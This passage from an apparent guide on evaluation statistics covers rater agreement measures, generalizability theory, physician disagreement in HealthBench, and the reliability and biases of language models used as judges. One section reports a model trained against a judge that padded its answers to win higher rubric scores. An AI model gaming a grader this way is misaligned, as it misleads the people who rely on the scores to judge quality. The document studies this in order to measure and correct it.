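A constant difference between raters doesn't affect correlation, so correlation is a poor test of whether they give the same scores. It doesn't affect the ICC for consistency either, but the ICC for absolute agreement includes it as unwanted variance. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both ICCs. Nearly equal values mean the raters are about equally strict, while a clearly higher value for consistency means some raters are stricter than others.

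Whether strictness matters depends on how the developer will use the scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that strictness may have little effect when researchers rank items by average rating, but matters when they compare ratings with a fixed cut-off. Strictness doesn't put B's lead in doubt as long as each rater scores both versions' answers to a prompt. But if the developer plans to release a version only when its score reaches 70, a strict pair of raters could block a release that a lenient pair would allow.

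A low coefficient for absolute scores can mean that raters rank the answers differently, not just that some are stricter than others. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) compared alpha with rank correlation for three model judges and found both about equally low, so the judges were ordering the answers differently too.

### Labels such as "substantial"

Researchers often describe a coefficient with a word. In the best-known scheme, which Landis and Koch published in 1977, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary but thought them a useful guide.

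These labels mean little, because the same rate of agreement can get different ones depending on the statistic and the share of answers that pass. The raters who agreed on 86 of 100 answers have "substantial" agreement by kappa if they pass half the answers, but "fair" agreement if they pass 90%. By AC1, their agreement in the 90% case is "almost perfect". *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports the same problem in diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder, where one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the labels for AC1, because its values aren't comparable with those of kappa.

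The labels also don't show how uncertain each kappa is. With only 100 answers, a simple approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.86 for the kappa of 0.72, which runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect". For the kappa of 0.22, the interval is about −0.16 to 0.60. James recommends reporting such intervals, which are more useful than the labels.

The threshold for acceptable agreement depends on how the scores will be used. Agreement that is good enough for comparing two assistants over hundreds of answers may be far too low for deciding whether one student passes an exam.

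### Averaging several raters

Averaging the scores of several raters is more reliable than using one. The *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts by how much:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here, r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters. Ispir and colleagues' ratings of dental chatbots implied a single-rater reliability of about 0.45. With two raters, reliability rises to 0.90 / 1.45, or 0.62, and with five it reaches 2.25 / 2.80, or 0.80. Each extra rater adds less than the one before, so reaching 0.90 would take 11 raters.

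In *BenGER*, a study of German legal reasoning by Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), three reviewers each graded the same 45 solutions to exam-style cases without knowing who or what had written them. The ICC was 0.63 for one reviewer and 0.84 for the average of three. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same 0.84 when applied to the single-reviewer figure.

Despite an ICC of 0.84, the three reviewers' highest and lowest grades for a solution differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100. Nagl and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Hufeld, in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams. The highest and lowest grades for an exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale of 0 to 18, and only 42% of grades were within one point of the exam's average. A student's grade could therefore depend heavily on who marked the exam, even if the average of several markers' grades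 would be fairly stable.

Reliability also varied with the kind of solution. The single-reviewer ICC was 0.71 for solutions written by people alone, 0.69 for those written by language models, and 0.46 for those written by people with AI help. The reviewers may have disagreed more about the AI-assisted solutions, or those solutions may have been closer to each other in quality. Either would lower the ICC, so it can't be used to determine which explanation is right. Each figure is also based on only 15 solutions.

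The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and make independent errors, so it doesn't account for mistakes they share. Readers also need to know whether a reported ICC is for one rater or for an average, since the same ratings can give an ICC of 0.45 for one rater and 0.80 for the average of five.

### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory* divides the variation in scores by source, whereas most of these coefficients treat disagreement as a single quantity. A score may vary because the answers differ in quality, one rater is stricter, a task is harder, the instructions are worded differently, or the rater is tired that day. Researchers use the theory to estimate how much variance each source contributes, then predict how reliable the scores would be with more raters, tasks, wordings or occasions.

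Sources can also combine. If one rater is stricter than another about every answer, they differ in severity. If two raters prefer different answers, there is an *interaction* between rater and answer, which changes the ranking.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial for researchers who use language models as raters, works through an example with simulated data, so the numbers illustrate the method and aren't estimates for any real model. In the example, 120 learners of English each write a request to a professor for more time. Three models score every request from 0 to 5, five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric, which makes 7,200 ratings.

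| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Real differences between requests | 67.5% |
| Models rank requests differently | 9.5% |
| Repeated runs differ, plus unexplained error | 6.7% |
| Some models are stricter | 4.8% |
| Ranking depends on the combination of model and wording | 4.5% |
| Some wordings produce stricter scores | 3.3% |
| Wordings rank requests differently | 3.2% |
| Strictness of a wording depends on the model | 0.5% |

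For ranking the requests, only the sources that change their order count as error. Averaging over w wordings, m models and r runs reduces that error:

error = 3.2 / w + 9.5 / m + 4.5 / (w × m) + 6.7 / (w × m × r)

generalizability coefficient = 67.5 / (67.5 + error)

With one wording, one model and one run, the error is 23.9 and the coefficient is 0.74. For absolute scores, where strictness also matters, Kishore's corresponding coefficient is 0.67.

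A researcher who only repeated the same rating would have seen much higher agreement. When one model used the same wording five times, Krippendorff's alpha for the five runs had a median of 0.93. Repetition can't reveal a model's own quirks because they recur in every run, so alpha counts them as real differences between requests.

The equation also shows what to buy with a limited budget.

| Wordings × models × runs | Ratings per request | Coefficient |
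|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Three models rating each request once are more reliable than one model rating it five times. Repeating runs to get 60 ratings instead of 12 adds almost no reliability.

The coefficient also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the scores only have to represent the ratings of these three models, differences between the models no longer count as error, and the coefficient for the 12-rating design rises from 0.93 to 0.98. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for that narrower claim. A researcher who wants to know how any capable model would rate the answers has to use the lower figure, which is itself uncertain because three models are too few to estimate how much models in general vary.

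The same analysis works with human raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied it to real essay scores. With two tasks and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters, and adding tasks improved both. To reach the study's target with one human rater, each student would need to write at least four essays of each type. With two human raters, two essays of each type would be enough. Both plans need four ratings per student for each type, but students write half as much when there are two raters.

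### Physicians' disagreements in HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, provides an unusually large set of expert ratings. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. In each judgement, a physician decided whether a model's response met one of 34 criteria. The judgements covered 29,511 *cases*, each pairing one response with one criterion. The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of judgements, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

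Borgohain and Mariathas first divided the variance in the yes/no labels by source.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician judged the case | 2.4% |
| Which criterion they applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The first row measures severity. Few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest, so replacing the strictest ones would hardly reduce disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outliers, the share of disputed cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

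The 81.8% in the last row includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between responses that the physicians agreed about. Borgohain and Mariathas treat all of it as case-specific disagreement, but their model has no separate term for the case. The other published figures allow a rough estimate of the split. With a pass rate of 77%, random labels would disagree 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), while the physicians disagreed much less often, 22.5% of the time. This suggests that about 60 of the 81.8 points are disagreement and about 20 are differences between responses that both physicians recognized.

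Differences between criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the method. The criterion had a much larger effect on whether a response passed. Physicians disagreed slightly more often on criteria that called for value judgements than on factual ones. Rewriting the worst criteria might therefore help a little, but most disagreements would probably remain.

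Most of the other explanations that the researchers tested did poorly:

- Disagreement differed a little between medical specialties, but no two of the 26 were reliably different from each other.
- Physicians who seemed to be judging cases in their own specialty disagreed about as often as others. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person judged.
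- HealthBench's own labels for themes and types of criterion left the unexplained variance almost unchanged.
- A model that used features such as the length of the response could barely predict which cases would be disputed. It scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Physicians agreed more about clearly good responses than about borderline ones. Part of this pattern is automatic, because physicians can't disagree much about a response that nearly all of them pass. When the researchers judged quality without using the case in question, quality explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

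The most useful finding concerns missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled the uncertainty in some of the conversations. *Reducible* uncertainty comes from gaps that more information could fill, such as missing context or an ambiguous question. *Irreducible* uncertainty comes from medicine itself, when the right course is unclear even to someone who has all the facts. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 8,526 cases with these labels.

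| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds of a dispute, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 times |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 times |

The odds of dispute are the number of disputed cases divided by the number of undisputed ones. They were 28.0 / 72.0 with reducible uncertainty and 13.2 / 86.8 with none, an odds ratio of about 2.55. The 95% interval is 2.13 to 3.06, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. For genuine medical ambiguity, the interval is 0.82 to 1.25, which is consistent with no effect or a modest one in either direction.

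Doctors didn't disagree more about the medically ambiguous cases, possibly because they could agree that a good response should admit the ambiguity. But if the conversation omits the patient's age, one doctor may assume a child and another an adult, or they may disagree about whether the model should have asked.

The comparison was not an experiment, so conversations with missing context may also have been harder to judge for other reasons. Although the odds more than doubled, the type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing context would settle some disagreements but leave many unresolved.

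No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had previously classed as borderline and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. In addition, 94.1% of the HealthBench cases had only two judges, so when judges disagreed, there was usually no way to tell which opinion was unusual.

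For A and B, the developer could look for prompts with missing facts before rating starts. "Should I fix my mortgage rate?" leaves out how long the borrower will stay in the house. Adding that fact would probably make raters agree more, but real users often leave out such facts, and an assistant should be able to handle that. The developer could keep the prompt as it is and state in the rubric whether a good answer should ask for the missing fact, cover both possibilities, or state an assumption and use it.

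### What disagreement does to a comparison of averages

Low agreement is a serious problem when scoring a single answer, but often a smaller one when comparing averages. Suppose one rating is typically off from an answer's proper score by 0.8 of a level, or 20 points out of 100, and each version has 400 ratings for coherence. If the errors are independent, the average of those ratings is typically off by 20 / √400, or 1 point. The developer couldn't trust any one coherence score but could still compare the two averages, after allowing for the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

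Errors that depend on the version don't average out as easily. If some raters prefer B's style and others prefer A's, using more prompts would measure these raters' preferences more precisely but would not show whether other raters share them. In generalizability theory, this is an interaction between rater and version, and only more raters can reduce the error it causes. So the developer should report B's lead for each rater as well as the average.

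Adding prompts or raters doesn't reduce a bias that all the raters share. If everyone scores long answers half a level higher, 32 more long answers out of 200 are enough to give B a two-point lead over A.

Kishore built a length bias into the simulated data to show that agreement checks would miss it. The average of the models' scores correlated at 0.88 with the average of the simulated human scores and met the usual standards for automatic scoring. Yet the models gave an extra 0.23 points on a 0-to-5 scale for each standard deviation increase in length. Kishore found the bias by checking whether the gap between the models' scores and the human scores grew with length.

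That check works only if the other group of raters doesn't share the bias. If people also reward length, the developer could test for this as with hedging, by padding some of A's answers without adding content and seeing whether they score higher.

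## Language models as raters

A program runs a model judge by sending a language model the prompt, the answer and a criterion with its levels, and asking for a score in a fixed format. The developer of A and B would send one request per criterion for each answer, or 1,600 requests in all.

Rating answers with language models costs very little. Han and Kim collected 129,770 ratings from five judges in under 24 hours for $236.69, or about 0.2 cents each. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) spent about $460 on 110,571 requests, mostly to grade student essays. At those rates, the developer would pay between $3 and $7 per judge, compared with $200 to $6,400 for two human raters per answer, and could afford to score everything again with a reworded rubric or padded answers. Long research reports would cost more to rate.

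A judge still needs testing before use. Han and Kim first gave each judge 30 invented items that were obviously good or bad. Under one criterion, a medical response passes only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a bad response broke this rule but still passed it, as did GPT-6 Luna. A developer who looked only at the scores would have missed the error.

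Three kinds of agreement matter for a judge: agreement with itself when it scores an answer again, with other models, and with qualified people. High agreement of one kind doesn't guarantee high agreement of the others.

### Agreement with itself

Some language models repeat their scores almost exactly. Han and Kim had models score the same news summaries three times. Haiku's scores differed between two runs 2% of the time, while Luna's differed 25% of the time. Haiku ran at a temperature of zero, the setting that minimises randomness.

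In Sunkavalli's study, as in Kishore's simulation, repeating the ratings made them more stable but not more accurate. Nine of the 12 model judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single score, and the other three needed the average of two. But on three of four sets of English essays, the gap between even the best judge and the human marks was larger than the gap between two trained people.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, recommend checking a judge's consistency before comparing it with people, since a judge whose scores change with a stray line break can't be measuring quality reliably. They add typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to the judge's instructions and use a statistical model to separate the effect of the wording from real differences between answers. A judge passes if its measure of consistency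 varies by less than 10% between wordings and at least 70% of the variance in its estimates reflects real differences.

### Agreement with other models

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (March 2026), Song, Zheng and Xu had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score 32 models' answers to 100 writing tasks. Each judge scored every answer at 11 temperatures, which gave 105,600 ratings.

| What they compared | Measure | Result |
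|---|---|---|
| Rankings of the 32 models | Rank correlation | 0.99 |
| Scores for single answers | Correlation | 0.72 |
| Scores for single answers, including differences in strictness | ICC | 0.67 |

The rankings agree better partly because averaging over 100 tasks removes much of the disagreement about single answers. The models also differed widely. The best averaged 7.77 out of 10, and the worst, which had no training in following instructions, averaged 1.22, so almost any judge could tell those two apart. The models ranked second to fifth were only 0.21 points apart, and B's lead over A is equivalent to 0.18 on the same scale. A correlation of 0.99 across all 32 models is therefore weak evidence that judges can rank A and B correctly.

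Judges can also agree because they overlook the same thing. One task asked for a pitch to investors in a Chinese tutoring company. The judges gave one answer more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and projections, but none accounted for China's 2021 ban on this type of business. When Song and colleagues made the judges write down background knowledge about the subject before scoring, GPT-5.1 lowered its score to 3.7 and Claude to 6.5, while Gemini still gave 9.9.

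When each judge wrote its own rubric, the correlations between their scores were only 0.22 and 0.25 for the two models tested. Giving the judges the same five headings, such as "content" and "style", raised these to 0.54 and 0.70. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the agreement between judges comes from the shared rubric rather than shared judgement. But raters who score different qualities ought to disagree, and a rubric is meant to prevent that. The study has no human scores, so it can't show which set of ratings was more accurate.

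### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

If judges disagree because a rubric is ambiguous, clarifying the disputed parts should reduce the disagreement. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in a version-controlled file before running the evaluation, though they didn't use an outside registry.

The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored news summaries from SummEval, medical responses from HealthBench, and chatbot replies from USR Topical-Chat. All three datasets already had human ratings.

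Han and Kim divided the rubrics into 75 clauses and used a fifth of the data to find where the judges disagreed most. Opus rewrote 23 disputed clauses after seeing examples on which the judges had disagreed. As a control, it also rewrote 23 other clauses in the same way. The judges then scored the rest of the data with each version of the rubric.

The table shows the changes in agreement, with 95% intervals in brackets. Agreement among judges is measured with Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with people uses a different measure for each dataset, so those figures aren't comparable between rows.

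| Dataset | Among judges, against original rubric | With people, against original rubric | Among judges, against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |

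On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with one another but not detectably more with the experts. Rewriting the control clauses had little effect on agreement among judges, so the increase depended on which clauses were rewritten. No other result met Han and Kim's criteria for an effect. Agreement with physicians fell on HealthBench, but the fall was not significant after correction for the nine tests.

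Han and Kim attribute this to the rewriting model having no information about how the experts had interpreted an ambiguous clause. Its rewrite could lead all the judges to apply the same reading, even if the experts had used a different one. They suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, then using human ratings or the original instructions to decide what they should mean.

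The intervals are consistent with small changes in either direction. On HealthBench, the rewritten criteria covered only 15% of the items, so any effect there would have been hard to detect. Three of the five judges and the model that rewrote the clauses were Claude models.

### Severity and new versions of a judge

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit tested language model judges the way an examination board might test its markers. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays.

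The judges differed greatly in severity. Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. Yet every judge's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation did not reflect these differences. On the English essays, the most lenient and strictest judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

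Severity also changed when a company released a new version of a model.

| Change of judge | Change in score out of 1,000 | Equivalent out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −1.9 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | −7.1 |

Even the smallest change is almost as large as B's lead. If the developer scored A last spring and B today with an updated judge, the update alone could account for the difference. The same version of the judge has to score both, so the developer may need to score A again. That isn't always possible, since a judge can become unavailable, as one of Sunkavalli's did during the study.

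The developer can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of answers and rescoring them regularly. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest change took about 100.

A constant difference in severity cancels out when one judge scores both versions, but severity may also depend on quality. Compared with human raters, all 11 judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones in two of the four sets of English essays. A judge that compresses the scale like this would understate a real gain. In another set, the pattern was generally the reverse.

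Severity matters most when a score has to reach a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays and wrongly passed 1%. Adjusting its scores using 100 human-marked essays cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes to 16%, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong.

These results may not transfer directly to A and B, because the judges graded student essays, not models' answers. The Brazilian marks also came from practice websites that don't identify who did the marking.

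### Halo

*Halo* is the effect of one overall impression on every criterion, which could make one improvement in B look like four.

Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a rater's scores on different criteria, after allowing for each essay's overall quality. The correlation averaged 0.26 for the language model judges. For trained human raters, it was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another, which suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as people.

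But the judges and people had scored different essays on different criteria. When Sunkavalli had judges score the same English essays on the same criteria as the people, the result reversed.

| Essays | Judges, median | Two trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, partly because the second comparison was planned after the first result was known. There is better evidence for the remedy of scoring each criterion in a separate request, which roughly halved the halo, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 across six inexpensive judges. The developer's 1,600 separate requests are therefore worth their small extra cost.

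### Agreement with qualified people

Model judges can agree well with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model judges for health tasks. The median Cohen's kappa between judges and experts was 0.78 (range 0.59 to 0.88) across ten studies that reported it, and the median percent agreement was 83% across 13 studies.

Most of the 134 studies don't contribute to these figures, and researchers may be less likely to publish results from a judge that failed. The results also depend on the task. The highest kappa was for judging the quality of medical images, while agreement was generally lower for subjective tasks such as scoring counselling. In one study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when validating medical concepts but only 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts.

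A judge's agreement rate also depends on the human standard used. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

Results outside medicine are also encouraging. In Nagl and colleagues' study of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini's scores for 45 solutions had a correlation of 0.76 with the average scores of three human reviewers. Its overall average was within 0.01 points of theirs on a scale of 0 to 100. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult judging tasks, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6, but an average of only 0.467 for three OpenAI models. The developer therefore can't assume a judge from a leading company will do well.

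### When a judge can replace a person

A kappa of 0.70 doesn't show whether a judge is good enough, because people may agree with one another no better than that. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with the people it would replace:

1. At least three people and the judge score the same 50 to 100 answers.
2. The evaluator leaves out one person and checks, for each answer, whether the judge or that person is closer to the remaining people. A tie counts as a win for both.
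3. The evaluator subtracts an allowance from the person's win rate, because the judge is cheaper, and tests whether the judge's win rate is significantly higher than what remains.
4. The evaluator repeats this for each person and corrects for the number of tests.
5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the judge wins on 80 of 100 answers and the person on 75, with 55 ties counted as wins for both. The judge's lead could easily be due to chance. With an allowance of 15 percentage points, however, the judge has to beat only 60%, and 80% is significantly higher (p is about 0.002). The test includes this allowance because the judge's ratings are cheaper, so a judge can pass even if it is slightly worse than the person.

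On nine of Calderon and colleagues' ten datasets, at least one of six older models passed with some form of prompt. In the legal study, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat three of five reviewers on solutions written by people, while the other four judges failed. But each reviewer scored only 7 to 21 solutions, so the 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's win rate ran from 15% to 95%. All six judges did worse on solutions written by language models, where GPT-5.4-mini beat none of the reviewers. Two of the judges in Kumar's study of disaster reports were also less accurate on machine-written text.

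The original test needs the same people to score every answer, so it wouldn't work if the developer divided the prompts among ten raters. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They draw a random sample of answers with several human ratings each, replace one rating per answer with the judge's, and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha. They repeat this many times, and the judge passes if they can be confident that it doesn't increase disagreement by more than a set margin, normally 10%. If people had an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement would be 0.40. The judge could raise that to 0.44, so alpha would have to stay above 0.56.

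Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), or 95 (47%) when each used its best of five prompting methods. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because five attempts give a judge more chances to pass by luck. About 100 answers are often enough for the test, but each answer needs at least three human ratings, so the developer would have to add a third rater for those answers.

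A judge that passes either test is about as good as a typical rater from the group, but its mistakes may still affect A and B unequally.

### How judge error distorts a small gain

Suppose the judge now gives each answer a pass or a fail. It passes 90% of good answers and wrongly passes 20% of bad ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls the share of good answers passed the judge's *sensitivity* and the share of bad answers failed its *specificity*, which here is 80%. The judge's pass rate is

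pass rate = share good × 0.90 + share bad × 0.20

If 70% of A's answers are good, the judge passes 69%. The table compares this with three possible versions of B.

| Version | Answers that are good | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 20% | 69.0% |
| B is better | 73% | 90% | 20% | 71.1% |
| B only sounds better | 70% | 90% | 27% | 71.1% |
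| B is better but sounds worse | 73% | 87% | 20% | 68.9% |

When B is truly better by 3 points, the measured gain is only 2.1 points on average. The judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, so replacing a bad answer with a good one adds an average of 0.7 passes.

When B only sounds better, the judge's scores show the same gain of 2.1 points, although the quality of the answers hasn't improved. The whole gain comes from the judge wrongly passing about four more of the 60 bad answers among B's 200. In the last row, a slightly less appealing style hides a real improvement.

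### Correcting the scores with human labels

If people label a sample of answers as good or bad, the developer can estimate the judge's error rates and reverse their effect:

share good = (judge's pass rate − share of bad answers passed) / (share of good answers passed − share of bad answers passed)

For the better version of B, this gives (0.711 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 73%, which is correct.

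The error rates have to be measured on the version whose score is being corrected. If B only sounds better and the developer uses the rates measured on A, the formula again gives 73%, which raises the false gain from 2.1 points to 3. With B's own false positive rate of 27%, the formula gives (0.711 − 0.27) / (0.90 − 0.27), or 70%.

Correcting for the judge's errors also adds uncertainty, because the error rates are estimates. Suppose people label 100 of A's answers and find 70 good and 30 bad. With only 30 bad answers, the estimate that the judge passes 20% of them has a standard error of about 7 points, which is as large as the change that made B look better.

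Even if the judge scored a million more of A's answers, the corrected figure would have a standard error of about 4.8 points, compared with 4.6 from the 100 human labels alone. The formula's advantage is that the labelled sample can have a different mix of good and bad answers from the full set, so the developer could include extra bad answers to measure more precisely how often the judge wrongly passes them.

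When the labelled answers are a random sample, a simpler correction works better:

share good = judge's pass rate on all answers + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

With the same 100 labels and a million judged answers, the standard error is about 3.6 points, so adding the judge makes 100 human labels as informative as about 160 alone. That saving is useful, but much smaller than the price difference between a judge and a person might suggest. With only 200 answers per version, the developer may do better to have people label all of them.

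Both corrections assume that the human labels are right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if they aren't, the estimated error rates measure how often the judge disagrees with the human raters, not how often it is wrong. If the raters, like the judge, accept bad answers that sound good, the correction won't remove that bias.

### Length

Some model judges prefer long answers, as researchers often say, but recent results vary with the judge and the test. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a comparison of ways to reduce judges' biases, tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three preferred the longer answer, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 on the study's measure. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer at −0.12. When one answer was complete and the other had been cut short,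 all five usually chose the complete one, as they should.

*Reliability without Validity* found a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on one set of paired answers, but warns that other rubrics or tasks might give different results. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a preference for longer answers in three of four judges, and cautions that accuracy against human preferences can hide such differences between judges.

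Length bias may matter more if the developer used a judge to train B. In a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to get high rubric scores from GPT-4o-mini. Its answers to health questions grew from an average of 1,610 characters to 3,869. A length penalty during training brought the average down to 1,815 without lowering the final score, so most of the extra text had been unnecessary. If the developer did train B with a judge, they should use a different one to compare B with A.

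### Preference for related models

A judge may favour its own answers or those of related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested older judges that can process images, and all of them favoured their own output to some extent. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a relatively strong preference and GPT-4o a weak one. Nine of 12 pairings among related Qwen models also showed a preference.

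Such results are hard to interpret because a simple difference in scores can reflect both bias and real differences in quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) makes this point and notes that studies which adjust for quality have still found some preference for related models. One possible cause is that related models share gaps in their knowledge, so a judge may miss errors it would have made itself.

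The effect isn't always large enough to change a ranking. When Nagl and colleagues ranked 12 systems with six judges from several companies, the other judges' rankings correlated with the main judge's at 0.92 to 0.97. But as with the writing tasks, the systems differed widely in quality, so a bias too small to change that ranking could still reverse the order of A and B.

If B is built on a newer model from the judge's own family and A is not, the developer should add a judge from another company. For a more direct check, the developer can have people score a random sample of answers from both versions and compare their scores with the judge's. If the judge scores A's answers 1 point higher than people do and B's answers 3 points higher, its bias accounts for B's entire 2-point lead. The comparison can't show whether the bias comes from model family, length or tone, but the developer doesn't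 need to know the cause to discount the lead.

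## Whether a small difference is more than noise

B's two-point lead depends partly on luck. B may be better on mortgages than on schools, so a set of prompts with more mortgage questions would favour it. Models generate text partly at random, so either version might have given a better or worse answer if run again on the same prompt. Other raters, or the same raters on another day, might have scored the answers differently.

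A model's score can vary with the answers sampled, the questions chosen, the language tested and the judge's ratings. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) tested models on questions in several languages. For Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, the score in one language had a standard deviation of 0.74 points when they sampled new answers and 0.95 points when they redrew the questions. Scores varied far more across languages, with a standard deviation of 5.05 points. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 44.7% of the variance in model judges' scores came from differences between repeated ratings of the same item.

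Which sources of variation count as noise depends on the claim. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public. A learner who only wants to pass that test can ignore how they would do on other questions. The developer has to consider other questions, because users will send prompts that aren't among the 200 test questions.

### The standard error of a difference

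Let s be the standard deviation of the scores, roughly the typical distance between one prompt's score and the average. When n prompts are independent, their variances add, so the sum of the scores has a variance of n × s². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

standard error of an average = s / √n

Suppose both versions' scores have a standard deviation of 15. Each average then has a standard error of 15 / √200, or 1.06 points. If A and B had answered different prompts, their errors would be independent, and the variances would add again:

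standard error of the difference = √(1.06² + 1.06²) = 1.5

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so here it runs from −0.9 to 4.9. If the developer repeated the study many times with new prompts, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. This one includes zero, so the lead is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### Pairing

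A and B answered the same prompts, though, and a hard prompt tends to lower both scores. Subtracting A's score from B's on each prompt removes that shared difficulty. The variance of the differences is

s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B

where r is the correlation between the two versions' scores. If r is 0.68, this comes to 225 + 225 − 306 = 144, so the differences have a standard deviation of 12. The standard error falls to 12 / √200, or 0.85, and the interval becomes 0.3 to 3.7. The lead is now significant, and the developer has collected no new data.

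*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this reduction in variance "free" and recommends pairing wherever possible. Pairing helps only if the versions tend to do well or badly on the same prompts.

### Related prompts

The paired interval is probably too narrow, because the 200 prompts include five on each topic and so probably aren't independent. If B gives better advice than A on one question about phone bans, it will probably do so on the next one too.

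To see what this does, take m differences on one topic, each with variance s² and a correlation of ρ with the others. The variance of their sum contains m variances and m × (m − 1) covariances of ρ × s². Dividing by m² gives

variance of the topic's average = (s² / m) × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

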